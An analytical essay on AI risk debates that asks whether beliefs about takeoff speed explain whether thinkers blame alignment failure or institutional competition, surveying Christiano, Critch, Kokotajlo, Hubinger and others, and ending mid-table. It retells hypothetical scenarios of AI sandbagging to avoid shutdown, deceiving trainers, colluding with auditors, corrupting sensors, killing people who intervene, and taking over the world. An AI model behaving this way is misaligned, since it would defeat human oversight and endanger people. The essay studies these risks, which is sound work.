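# Whether Beliefs About AI Takeoff Speed Predict Where Risk Thinkers Locate Catastrophe

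## The claim and what it would take to confirm it

*Takeoff* is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People have argued since at least 2008 about how long takeoff will last. Many of them also fear that it will end in catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, but they disagree about what would cause the catastrophe.

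Technical pessimists attribute the risk of AI catastrophe mainly to the difficulty of alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people want. Structural pessimists attribute it mainly to competition, incentives and failed coordination among the people and institutions that use AI, and would expect trouble even if each system served its user fairly well. A common explanation for the split is that technical pessimists expect a fast takeoff and structural pessimists expect a slow one. If that is right, a good part of their disagreement about what will go wrong comes from disagreement about takeoff speed, and better forecasts of that speed might settle it.

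In a technical catastrophe, a laboratory could train a system that ends up with goals its makers never intended. The system is already cleverer than any person, but not yet clever enough to build a weapon that would kill everyone, and it works out that its makers would switch it off if they knew its goals. It therefore pretends to be less clever than it is for a year, until it can build the weapon. This catastrophe is technical because nothing else would have gone wrong if the system had the goals its makers intended. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, uses nearly this case (his system has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it needs 800 to build the weapon) to explain the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known technical pessimist.

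*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a structural catastrophe. Firms hand decisions to AI because those that insist on close human oversight lose to those that don't. As wages dry up, states come to rely on taxes from AI profits instead of their citizens' labour, so they have less reason to care what citizens want. Meanwhile, the companies use their growing wealth to shape policy in their own favour. All this could happen even if every system had what the field calls intent alignment, meaning that it tries to do what its own user or operator wants. Kulveit and colleagues say outright that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, who published similar scenarios in 2021, calls such a process "robust agent-agnostic" because it continues no matter which agents carry out its steps. The word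 "structural" comes from AI governance, where Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe introduced "structural risks" as a category alongside accidents and misuse, according to *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022).

### Who has made the claim

JP Addison (2021) gives the plainest first-person version of the claim in *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. For years Addison had mostly believed in "fast-takeoff and therefore a unipolar world", meaning a world with one dominant AI system or project. By 2021 Addison was at least half-persuaded of a slow takeoff and a multipolar world, with several systems or projects of comparable power, and did not know what to do about it.

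When Addison expected a fast takeoff, the priorities were to get the leading laboratories to care about safety and to solve alignment as rigorously as possible, because there would be only one try. Under a slow takeoff, both priorities looked weaker. Laboratories would have more and more commercial reason to ignore safety, and alignment might be easier and so "less likely to be the thing that fails". Addison was now "much more worried about race-to-the-bottom dynamics", in which each competitor cuts corners because the others do. This is an example of the claim, because Addison's view of where disaster would come from changed along with Addison's belief about takeoff.

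Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied the same day that alignment research was a top priority whether takeoff was fast or slow. He argued that the problem can't wait even if takeoff is slow, because people can see software misbehaving and still not know how to fix it. Ten years might be too short, particularly as every relevant developer would then have to accept the fix. He also discussed the *alignment tax*, the extra resources needed to build a system safely. A low tax helps a careful project win the race in a fast, unipolar world, and it also matters in a slow, multipolar one because many firms have to accept the tax. They might all accept 1% more training time, but would be much less likely to accept a hundred times the computing power and three extra years of testing.

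Addison conceded that technical work stayed near the top of the list, but held that the technical problem gets easier when there is more than one try, while many of the competition problems get harder. Byrnes agreed, but would have said "less hard" rather than "easier". Another commenter, Mauricio, thought races to the bottom were a bigger risk in a slow takeoff, because AI that looks useful early gives more actors a reason to compete. But he also thought a slow takeoff leaves more room for warning shots, smaller accidents that alert people before a catastrophe. When he asked why large laboratories would neglect safety, Addison supposed that safe systems cost 10% more, and doubted that a trillion-dollar company would give up a tenth of its budget without heavy public pressure. Mauricio gave several reasons why a slow takeoff might make shareholders more willing to pay. Addison, who had put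 the claim most plainly, found them all reasonable and held the claim fairly loosely by the end of the week.

Alexander's essay on the 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes a similar argument. If takeoff is gradual, Alexander writes, people will see it coming and have time to test weaker systems, but the outcome will depend less on any one agent than on "the usual multi-agent dynamics of political and economic competition". If it is sudden, whoever has the first AI to take off will control the process, and the theory of alignment must be ready beforehand. He concludes that the slower a takeoff you expect, the less you should worry about getting every technical detail right in advance and the more you should work on steering governments and companies.

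Yet he gives the last word to a commenter, Raemon, who finds the gradual world potentially more frightening, in part because "dumb, boring ML [machine learning] systems run amok could kill everyone" before any superintelligence arrives. That is a technical failure in a slow takeoff, which few people should expect if the simple version of the claim is right.

Others assume the link without arguing for it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reports in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that some people think the danger from misaligned, power-seeking AI requires some combination of five features of the transition to advanced AI. These include a "concentrated take-off", which leaves a single actor far ahead of everyone else, and an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development. He thinks the emphasis of earlier writing may have led people to this view. The online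 *List of disagreements in AI safety* puts the question "what will failure look like?" under takeoff dynamics, but puts the question of how solvable coordination problems are under a different heading.

### What "slow" means

Informal definitions of takeoff broadly agree. The research group AI Impacts describes it as, roughly, AI's transition from having little influence in the world to having overwhelming influence. But people define its speed differently. The Global Priorities Project calls a takeoff fast if it lasts days, weeks or months and slow if it lasts years or decades. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "fast" for minutes to days, "moderate" for months or years, and "slow" for decades or centuries. Matthew Barnett collected the definitions then in use in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) because, when he pressed people who argued for a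 fast or slow takeoff, he repeatedly found that they meant something he hadn't expected.

The most widely used test of takeoff speed measures economic growth. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires steady growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. World output now grows at a little under 3% a year, based on Alexander's figure of one doubling about every 25 years. In a slow takeoff, output could rise from 100 to 119, 141, 168 and 200 over four years, then reach 400 a year later. The four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins because, if output has not been shrinking, any year in which it doubles also completes a four-year interval in which it at least doubles.

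So "slow" here is very fast by ordinary standards. World growth of 19% would already be unprecedented, and a takeoff that passes Christiano's test could be over in five or ten years, which Bostrom would have called moderate or barely slow. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that Christiano's "slow" really means "smooth", and that a smooth takeoff might well arrive sooner because AI would be contributing to AI development all along. The test also depends on useful AI reaching the market. Yudkowsky expects regulation to prevent that, in which case the growth figures might show little before the end.

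The useful way to sort people's views is by which of two scenarios they expect. In a slow (or soft) takeoff, AI transforms the economy over years before any system is overwhelmingly powerful. In a fast (or hard) takeoff, a system becomes overwhelmingly powerful within days to months, in a world that has changed little beforehand. Someone who expects one scenario can still assign some probability to the other. Christiano, the standard example of a slow-takeoff believer, told Alexander he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

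Continuity differs from speed. A takeoff is continuous if progress never jumps suddenly above its past trend, so a fast takeoff can still be continuous. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a third-tier journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society, even though the rate of progress is the same.

The number of actors can vary independently of both. It depends on whether anyone gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one actor to take control of the world. Speed and number are separate beliefs, even though Yudkowsky's fast takeoff includes such an advantage and Christiano's slow takeoff does not. An online *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* credits the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo with a scenario in which the world changes a great deal beforehand and no project jumps suddenly ahead, yet one project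 still ends up dominant. (The compiler finds this combination a little unstable and notes that Kokotajlo has several scenarios in mind.) Addison's use of "therefore" leaves out this possibility.

The AI safety researcher Thomas Larsen would prefer to stop talking about takeoff speeds altogether. He finds Christiano's threshold arbitrary, and thinks the terms make it easy to assume other things without saying so, such as that in a slow takeoff people will have recognized the danger or that alignment will be much easier. Someone replying to Larsen agrees that the names are bad but argues that the underlying spectrum, from continuous to discontinuous, has been a main source of disagreement in AI safety for about ten years. Both may be right. If people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect alignment to be easier, beliefs about speed will correlate closely with where people locate catastrophe,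 but beliefs about alignment could explain the whole correlation.

### Cause, remedy and work

The cause of a catastrophe is what goes wrong, and the remedy is what a person thinks would prevent it. A person's work is separate from both, since it depends on training, funding and which problems look neglected. The claim about takeoff is about causes. Alexander's conclusion, read strictly, is about work, and Byrnes's answer to Addison is about priorities, which puts it somewhere between remedy and work.

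Some risk thinkers recommend remedies that differ in kind from the cause they identify. Byrnes allows that there may be no way to build a safe general AI, which is a technical problem, but in that case he would want a worldwide ban on developing it, which is entirely a matter of coordination. Kulveit and colleagues blame competition and incentives, yet they call for technical research as well as governance. Sorting these people by what they recommend would therefore misplace at least some of them.

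A fourth thing to keep separate is how worried someone is. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra said that how much a person expects AI to boost scientific and technical progress is a good guide to their view of the risk. She may well be right, but her claim could be true even if technical and structural pessimists all shared the same forecast.

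Some people also expect both kinds of failure. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz treats alignment as part of a "Phase 1" that humanity must survive to reach "Phase 2", where competition strips people of control even if alignment to the user has succeeded. He thinks gradual disempowerment is "a lot like" slow takeoff, but he still takes the technical problem seriously. Classifying someone like him as one of the two pessimists depends heavily on how we interpret "mainly" in their definitions.

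### A hundred invented people

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 100 people fear AI catastrophe, and that 60 of them expect a slow takeoff and 40 a fast one.

| | Structural pessimists | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect slow takeoff | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Expect fast takeoff | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Of the 24 structural pessimists, 20 (83%) expect a slow takeoff, but two thirds of the people who expect a slow takeoff are not structural pessimists. Someone who interviewed only structural pessimists would miss this and come away sure that the common explanation was correct.

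Beliefs about takeoff speed predict where people locate catastrophe to a degree. One in three slow-takeoff believers is a structural pessimist, compared with one in ten fast-takeoff believers. But knowing what each person thinks about takeoff would not change the best guess about their view, which is "not structural" for all hundred people and is right 76 times. Testing this on real people requires all four cells of the table, including the slow-takeoff believers who worry mainly about alignment, and a list of well-known structural pessimists supplies only one column.

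Establishing whether beliefs about speed *explain* beliefs about location is harder. Suppose 40 of the slow-takeoff believers and 8 of the fast-takeoff believers expect a multipolar world. Suppose also that half of the 40 and half of the 8 are structural pessimists, and that nobody who expects a single dominant project is one. That reproduces the table exactly (20 and 4), yet speed makes no difference among people who agree about the number of actors. Speed might still matter indirectly, if people expect many actors because they expect a slow takeoff. Or people might have derived both beliefs from a third, such as a belief about how easily AI developers copy each other. We can't determine which explanation is right from a table of opinions collected on one day.

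The remaining test is whether people who change their minds about speed also change their minds about where catastrophe lies. If they do, speed is a *crux*, a belief that would change the person's conclusion if it changed. In the invented numbers, if speed alone explained the difference, thirty fast-takeoff believers who came to expect a slow one should go from three structural pessimists to ten. Seven would change their view of catastrophe and twenty-three would not, so the claim would be neither refuted by a few researchers who changed their minds only about takeoff nor proved by one who changed both views. Other beliefs that change at the same time also matter. Addison went from fast to slow and from one actor to many in the same step, and the forum post doesn't show which change moved the worry.

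## What takeoff speed does and does not imply

Addison's two changes of mind, from a fast takeoff to a slow one and from one actor to many, would be connected if a slow takeoff tended to produce many actors. The best argument for the claim starts with that link. When takeoff lasts for years, rivals have time to copy whoever is ahead, so several companies or countries end up with AI of similar power. They compete, and those that spend heavily on safety fall behind those that don't. Meanwhile, engineers get years of experience with AI that misbehaves in small ways and fix the faults as they appear. By the time AI is overwhelmingly powerful, people have mostly solved the technical problems but not the competitive ones, so a catastrophe, if it comes, will be structural.

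In a fast takeoff, the leader gets too far ahead to catch before anyone can copy it, and nobody gets a second attempt. Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, gives this as the main reason to care whether a hard takeoff is possible, because any mistake in the AI's initial values would then matter much more. The outcome would depend on the goals of a single system, and setting those goals correctly is a technical problem.

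### The case that speed matters

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris made the best case that takeoff speed matters. He asked what the world will look like just before artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so the people who already fear extinction will have to do most of the alignment research themselves. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI is already a very big deal by then, and many alignment problems have shown up in products that don't threaten anyone's survival. Industry will work on those problems anyway, so the people who fear extinction should try to predict which alignment problems it will neglect and work on those.

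One of his examples is debate, a technique in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge spot errors. He had once thought that only people obsessed with alignment would come up with such techniques. By 2022 he thought that companies would obviously use simple versions, and that the open question was whether they would push the techniques to their limits. If they didn't, a catastrophe could happen years after someone had published the method that would have prevented it. That is much closer to a structural failure than the fast-takeoff version, in which nobody has the method.

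Shlegeris was writing about what work to do, however, and someone who follows his advice in a slow takeoff is still doing technical research. He did not argue that a slow takeoff moves the cause of catastrophe from technology to institutions. He also admits that he kept implicitly picturing a fast takeoff after he had mostly come to expect a slow one. If a specialist can be slow to work out what his own forecast implies, people's beliefs about speed and about the location of catastrophe might not match even if one logically implied the other.

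### Whether slow takeoff produces many actors

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a slow takeoff might still let one group gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. He accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. But he thought that, several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it stood 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a 3-year lead should be enough when progress is ten times faster, and a lead of about four months when it is a hundred times faster.

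Technology companies often have leads of that length, and secrecy can preserve them. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed another four years to build a bomb. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project would gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a soft takeoff.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (January 2021; DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo explains that he had earlier confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a project has 300 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals gain 100 ideas a year, the project is three years ahead. If the rivals speed up to 1,000 ideas a year, it is less than four months ahead.

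Kokotajlo compares the projects to two cars accelerating onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. If both rely on identical engines, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a wind, representing public research, supplies 90% of the leader's acceleration and pushes both cars equally, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. For a project that gets most of its ideas from others, keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century.

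This correction supports the common explanation. Kokotajlo told a commenter that it led him to nearly the opposite of his original conclusion, because progress spread over many projects is a big part of what makes a takeoff soft. But he still thought that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He also thought a small organization might take over a large one instead of outproducing it. For example, a company might use better technology to lobby its way to control of the US government. Kokotajlo answered "maybe" when another commenter asked whether the power to dominate depends on the lead in ideas after all, in which case those 300 secret ideas might be as valuable as ever.

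The value of a lead also depends on what else speeds up. The researchers Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin explained this in 2021 with two extreme cases. Suppose AI makes research 100 times faster and one project is a year ahead. If spying, hiring and copying continue at today's pace, rivals still need a year to catch up, and the leader's advantage equals a century of progress at today's rate. If everything in society speeds up 100 times, rivals catch up in less than four days instead of a year. The leader's advantage then equals one year of progress at today's rate, and a single winner is as unlikely as it is now. The middle row below adds an invented case between the two.

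| Speed of research | Speed of copying | Time rivals need to catch up | Lead, in years of today's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times today's | Same as today's | 1 year | 100 |
| 100 times today's | 10 times today's | About 5 weeks | 10 |
| 100 times today's | 100 times today's | Under 4 days | 1 |

Clarke and Martin expect something between the extremes, because sharing new ideas depends on people and institutions, which AI will speed up less than research. A faster takeoff should therefore make a single winner more likely, though they say the size of the effect is highly uncertain.

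Nobody knows how large an advantage would be decisive. It may be smaller than the substantial share of the world's output or computing power that an economist might expect the winner to need. Martin points out that Hitler controlled almost none of the world's resources in 1920 and a significant share twenty years later. So slow takeoff favours many actors but doesn't guarantee them. Fast takeoff doesn't guarantee a single actor either. Critch has described a takeoff lasting several months in which the key breakthrough spreads quickly and several systems become superintelligent together.

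### Competition before and during takeoff

A fast-takeoff catastrophe only requires someone to build and release a dangerous system once, whereas a slow one requires companies and governments to keep deploying dangerous AI for years, often while people can see that something is wrong. Martin observes that anyone who predicts a slow catastrophe must explain why companies and governments would do this, and the usual explanation is competition. This is some of the best support for the claim, because a slow catastrophe needs strong competitive pressure in a way that a fast one does not.

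It is uncertain whether competition would be that strong. Martin compares two precedents. Countries have refrained from using nuclear weapons as ordinary weapons of war, even where they might have gained a temporary advantage. On climate change, scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but emissions remain a problem. He thinks AI would resemble the nuclear case only if a smaller version of the disaster happened first, the harm followed quickly from the bad decision, and people were sure of the harm in advance. A slow takeoff might supply some of that evidence while adding competitors, so having many actors doesn't by itself mean that safety will erode.

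A fast takeoff ends the competition between developers only once the takeoff has begun, so a race beforehand can still help cause a catastrophe. For example, a company might want six more months to test a system but skip the tests because a rival is three months behind. Within a week, the system could be beyond anyone's control. A technical pessimist can fairly call this an alignment failure, since the system had the wrong goals. The race is also a structural cause, because without the rival the company would have run the tests and might have found the fault.

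"AI 2040", a policy roadmap by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, treats racing as a cause. According to Lawfare, it envisions the United States and China being extremely open about AI research to prevent a race and delay superintelligence. That remedy makes sense at any takeoff speed.

### Whether trial and error removes the technical problem

The hope that people can fix faults as they go depends on continuity at least as much as on speed. Matthew Barnett, in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), points out that continuous progress need not be slow. Through a series of minor improvements, one kind of image generator went from producing crude black-and-white faces in 2014 to nearly photorealistic ones by late 2018. Continuous progress can also leave power unevenly spread. Rifles improved gradually, yet countries rich enough to make them had a large advantage over those that weren't.

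Barnett thinks that continuity makes trial and error much more workable. Each new AI would be only slightly better than its predecessors, including the ones people use to monitor it, and a failure might look more like a bad product launch than a takeover. But people also need time between one system and the next. Suppose the ability of the best systems doubles every month, and engineers need six months to understand and repair a serious fault. Progress is smooth, but by the time the repair is ready, the best systems are 64 times as capable as the one it was designed for.

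Even if developers have plenty of time to fix an AI's faults, their fixes may only hide them. Developers train AI partly by rewarding behaviour that people judge to be good, and this can also reward behaviour that only looks good. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* describes an imaginary system, Alex, that understands how its developers train it. Because human judgement has systematic errors, Alex sometimes earns more reward by deceiving people than by being honest. While people remain in control, its best strategy is to appear safe at all times.

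A commenter on Shlegeris's post applied this to slow takeoff. The commenter argued that companies will work on a problem until customers stop noticing it, but have no incentive to fix problems nobody can see. The danger might then be no more obvious late in a slow takeoff than at the start. Shlegeris disagreed, saying that people had noticed Facebook's news feed was optimized for clicks in ways they disliked. He expected them to notice slight misalignment in other AI they used, too. The commenter replied that Facebook had changed its methods because people noticed. Both could be right about different faults, but technical pessimists most fear the hidden ones.

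Martin calls alignment "hackable" to the extent that people can correct misbehaviour with incremental fixes, such as better monitoring or adjusted rewards. In one example, an AI that runs a factory colludes with the auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist, and people respond by adding checks that reveal the collusion and penalizing it. In a fast takeoff, hackability doesn't matter because nobody has time for fixes. Martin expects a slow takeoff to go best if such fixes either always work or never work. If they work however capable AI becomes, people can keep correcting problems until AI is safe. If they never work, he hopes repeated accidents will persuade people to slow down.

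The dangerous case is the intermediate one, where fixes work on weaker systems, people grow confident and hand over more decisions, and the fixes then fail on systems too capable to correct. In 2021 Martin saw strong reasons to think AI development was heading this way. The result would be a technical catastrophe after years of apparently successful trial and error. If fixes never worked, a catastrophe would probably require people to carry on despite repeated accidents, which points to a structural cause. Two people who both expect a ten-year takeoff could therefore disagree about where to locate catastrophe just because they disagree about how hackable alignment is.

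Martin also acknowledges that there might be few accidents to learn from. If AI systems can plan far ahead from the start, the factory's AI and an AI auditor might both wait because they foresee that people would catch them.

### Similarity among AI systems

The argument from speed leaves out how much AI systems resemble each other. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, lists this "homogeneity" as a feature of takeoff alongside speed, continuity and how concentrated power is. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed in 2020 that homogeneity matters more than speed or continuity.

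Hubinger expects advanced systems to be very similar to one another. Training one will cost far more than running it, so its developer will run many copies, and most other organizations will buy or license it. Those that build their own will copy a method that has already worked, because a failed attempt would be expensive. Early systems will also help build later ones, which should be about as aligned as their predecessors.

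If so, either nearly all advanced AI will be aligned or nearly all will be misaligned. Misaligned systems could cooperate easily and turn on people all at once, with no smaller betrayal first as a warning. Getting the first system right would then matter about as much as it does in a fast takeoff, even if takeoff were slow, continuous and multipolar. Hubinger considers that combination quite plausible.

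One critic replied that companies will further train the same basic system for different jobs, which could make some versions better aligned than others. The critic also expected warnings from systems that try to deceive people but do it badly. Hubinger thought developers would catch such systems in training, but conceded that similarity between systems wouldn't prevent such warnings.

Even if Hubinger is only partly right, the number of companies is a poor guide to the number of independent AI systems. Kokotajlo made a similar point in an interview with Rodriguez. He said that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, about ten minds will decide almost everything, and nobody can choose those minds' values because alignment remains unsolved. That world may well be multipolar if we count companies, but its central problem is the technical one of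 alignment.

### How much of the argument survives

Some people may find the argument convincing because of how they define "slow". Kokotajlo has proposed calling a takeoff slow to the extent that it has warning shots, diverse AI systems, widespread concern about risk, many leading projects and a generally strange, fast-changing world. With that definition, slow takeoff brings many actors and early warnings automatically. With Christiano's growth test it may not, because people could lose control of AI before it has had much effect on the economy. Kokotajlo's precedent is that European powers ruled most of the Americas by 1700, well before world growth took off. (He gave this precedent less weight after a commenter showed that growth in Britain was already unusually fast by then.)

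With the growth test, each step is at best a tendency, and a conclusion that depends on several tendencies is less certain than any one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a slow takeoff has a 70% chance of producing several comparable actors, that competition among them then has a 70% chance of ruining safety, and that trial and error independently has a 70% chance of removing the serious technical faults. Suppose also that ruined safety or a remaining fault always leads to catastrophe. Of 100 slow takeoffs, about 34 would end in a purely structural catastrophe, 15 in a purely technical one and 15 in one with both causes, while 36 would avoid catastrophe. Someone who accepted every step at 70% should therefore expect technical faults to contribute to nearly half of all slow-takeoff catastrophes.

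The argument about fast takeoff is stronger in one respect. If a system becomes overwhelmingly powerful within days, people almost certainly have no chance to correct its goals afterwards, so they have to solve alignment beforehand. But this only shows when they must solve it, not why they might fail. The problem could be too hard, or a race could leave them too little time.

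## What the published catastrophe scenarios assume

Several people who fear AI catastrophe have written detailed scenarios of how it might happen. If the common explanation is right, the catastrophe should result from competition and failed coordination in the slow scenarios, and from AI with the wrong goals in the fast ones.

In September 2021, Clarke and Martin compared seven well-known scenarios by speed, by how many AI systems take over, and by what is wrong with those systems' goals. They called a scenario fast if AI's abilities jump suddenly, far above the past trend, and slow if progress is incremental. This definition mixes speed with continuity, but this matters little here because AI becomes superhuman within months in the fast scenarios and over years in the slow ones.

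Clarke and Martin distinguish two ways for an AI's goals to go wrong. In *outer* misalignment, developers reward the wrong thing and the AI learns to pursue it. For example, an AI rewarded for reducing reported crime might stop people from reporting crimes. In *inner* misalignment, the AI learns some other goal, such as not being switched off, and behaves well in training only because that serves its goal.

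The last column of the table draws on a follow-up that Martin published nine days later.

| Scenario | Speed | AI systems that take over | Misalignment | Part played by competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Fast | One | Outer or inner | Small, though a race may have led the developer to cut corners |
| Flash economy (Critch) | Fast | Several | Outer | Large |
| What failure looks like, part 1 (Christiano) | Slow | Many | Outer | Large |
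| Another (outer) alignment failure story (Christiano) | Slow | Many | Outer | Large |
| Production Web (Critch) | Slow | Many | Outer, and more severe | Very large |
| What failure looks like, part 2 (Christiano) | Slow | Many | Inner | Large |
| Soft takeoff with one winner (Kokotajlo) | Slow | One | Outer or inner | Probably a race for military or economic dominance |

The classic fast scenario, the brain in a box, fits the common explanation well. A single AI rapidly becomes better than people at every mental task, in a world much like today's, and seizes control. Its goal might be to maximize production, because its developers rewarded that, or something arbitrary that it picked up in training. Clarke and Martin doubt the difference would matter much to people living through it, because either AI would seek power and be able to take it.

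Kokotajlo's scenario starts with a slow takeoff but ends in nearly the same way, with a disaster that comes from the goals of a single AI. Companies deploy many AI systems, most of them misaligned to some degree, and each has reason to obey the law as long as the others are about as strong. Then one AI buys more computing hardware, invests in improving itself and pulls ahead until it can defeat everyone else.

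### Christiano's slow scenarios

Christiano wrote *What failure looks like* in 2019 because he thought catastrophe would probably not come from a sudden takeover by one malicious AI. In part 1, people use AI to run companies, police forces and much else. AI is much better at achieving goals that are easy to measure, such as raising reported life satisfaction, than at achieving what people actually want, such as good lives. For a while people notice the gap and correct the measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to reason about, and the AI used to fix it is also pursuing simple measures. Some countries try to slow down but soon fall behind economically and militarily. There may never be a moment when people agree that things have gone wrong.

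Part 2 adds AI systems that seek influence. Developers train AI by trying out a huge number of behaviours and keeping whatever scores well. A system that seeks influence will score well, because pleasing its developers is the best way to gain it. Such systems appear helpful as they spread through the economy. Once enough of them are in place, a war, natural disaster or cyberattack sets off a chain of failures from which people can't recover, and the systems stop obeying because they no longer gain anything by it.

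In both parts, competition helps explain why people keep using AI, but Christiano introduces them as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment". He was therefore describing what a technical failure would look like in a slow takeoff. He also wrote that in a fast enough takeoff the basic problems would be essentially the same, but would occur inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world. This counts heavily against the common explanation, at least for him, because speed would change where the disaster happens but not what causes it.

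In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (April 2021), Christiano gives competition a larger role. AI designs factories, weapons and investments that people no longer understand, so people judge its work by results, such as whether shareholders get paid and whether American cities survive in war games. Sometimes the results are false. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and in one war game the drones let the enemy take a city as long as messages from the city still look fine. Engineers add more sensors and bigger penalties, which work so well that visible problems almost disappear.

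The AI systems have only learned to make sure nobody ever reports a problem. They eventually do this by corrupting the sensors and stopping or killing anyone who tries to intervene. For a long time people could have shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would have become militarily irrelevant, and the United States and China never do so together.

Christiano's scenario requires both international rivalry and misaligned AI, and he has said that every machine in it is misaligned. The world goes from slightly strange to the end in about three years, though he guesses that it would really take between 3 and 30. He thinks the story would be much scarier if takeoff were much faster, and significantly less scary if it were much slower, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems. In this scenario, speed affects how likely people are to avoid the catastrophe. It may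 also affect what work is useful, since Christiano suspects that alignment research done well in advance is particularly valuable only if takeoff is much faster or society responds much worse than in his story.

### Critch's scenarios, slow and fast

Critch's stories challenge the common explanation most directly, because he tells much the same story at two speeds. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (March 2021) classifies takeoffs as slow or fast and as unipolar or multipolar. Critch leaves the unipolar cases to other writers and tells stories about both slow and fast multipolar takeoffs.

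In Andrew Critch's slow-takeoff scenario, the Production Web, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and rival technology companies use it to build software that recommends more profitable decisions. The software turns out to be able to do almost all of a manager's work, including settling disputes between staff. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind.

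Over time, the most automated companies in construction, materials, property and utilities start trading mainly with each other. Manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything join them, and together these companies need nothing from anyone else. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

For a while people live well, because the companies sell them huge quantities of goods at very low prices. But human-run banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Legal cases are hard to bring because American competition law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing very well.

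By the time everyone is certain that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the companies are too well defended to stop, and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air, and people die out.

Critch then varies who does what in the scenario. In one version, companies automate engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries relax their rules to attract business, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. People die out in every version, because the pressure to produce more remains no matter which jobs are automated first or which institutions fall behind.

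Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Persuading the whole group to skip the restaurant can even be easier than persuading one member. Similarly, he argues that aligning or shutting down a particular AI system may not stop the process, and could be harder than changing the structure around it.

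In the flash economy, this process takes only a little more than a year. On day 1, a fictional company called CoinMart launches a digital currency and free software that can bargain in ordinary language. Developers use the software to build automated organisations that arrange business deals and take a share of the profits. There are five of these organisations by day 30 and dozens by day 60.

By day 90, many of them can predict very reliably how companies and the stock market will behave. Some start anonymous news sites and leak true information that makes companies more eager to deal with them. By day 150, they have arrangements with almost every major company.

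In the second half of the year, one organisation begins building free homes, reaching 100,000 a day by the end of month 12. It gives homeowners cars and yachts so that they won't demand regulation when house prices fall. Early in the second year, news breaks that an automated organisation has persuaded every nuclear power to disarm, partly by sending armed drones to some of the leaders. Three organisations then start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories, and divide the planet into three sectors to avoid fighting. People die out for lack of the same resources as in the Production Web.

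Critch argues that such processes "can arise irrespective of the speed of the underlying 'host' agents", and he asks readers not to focus too much on takeoff speed. He expects several AI systems to be involved at any speed, partly because competition favours whatever produces things fastest.

The flash economy shows that a catastrophe can be fast and still depend on competition, but not that this could happen in a takeoff lasting only days. The automated organisations need months to copy each other's methods and make human companies depend on them. A single AI that became overwhelmingly powerful in a week would leave no time for that. Critch takes no position on how quickly these events could really happen.

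He also describes a fast scenario, the flash war, that doesn't involve misaligned AI. Two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, and each sets its system to respond to any attack by annihilating the enemy and its allies. One system malfunctions and everyone dies. In his second version, people make the final decision, but the outcome is the same because they have public instructions to retaliate and a false alarm misleads them.

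Critch accepts that the flash war is also an accident, and that more reliable detectors would make it less likely. But he counts the policy of answering threats with threats as an essential part of the cause. The flash war is the most clearly structural of his fast stories, although it needs hardly any takeoff, because the AI involved could be far less capable than a person at almost everything. He adds that a slow war would leave more time to make peace but could still kill everyone if each side reluctantly kept building deadlier robots.

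### What speed goes with

Clarke and Martin's seven scenarios fill all four boxes of Critch's grid.

| | One AI takes over | Several or many AIs take over |
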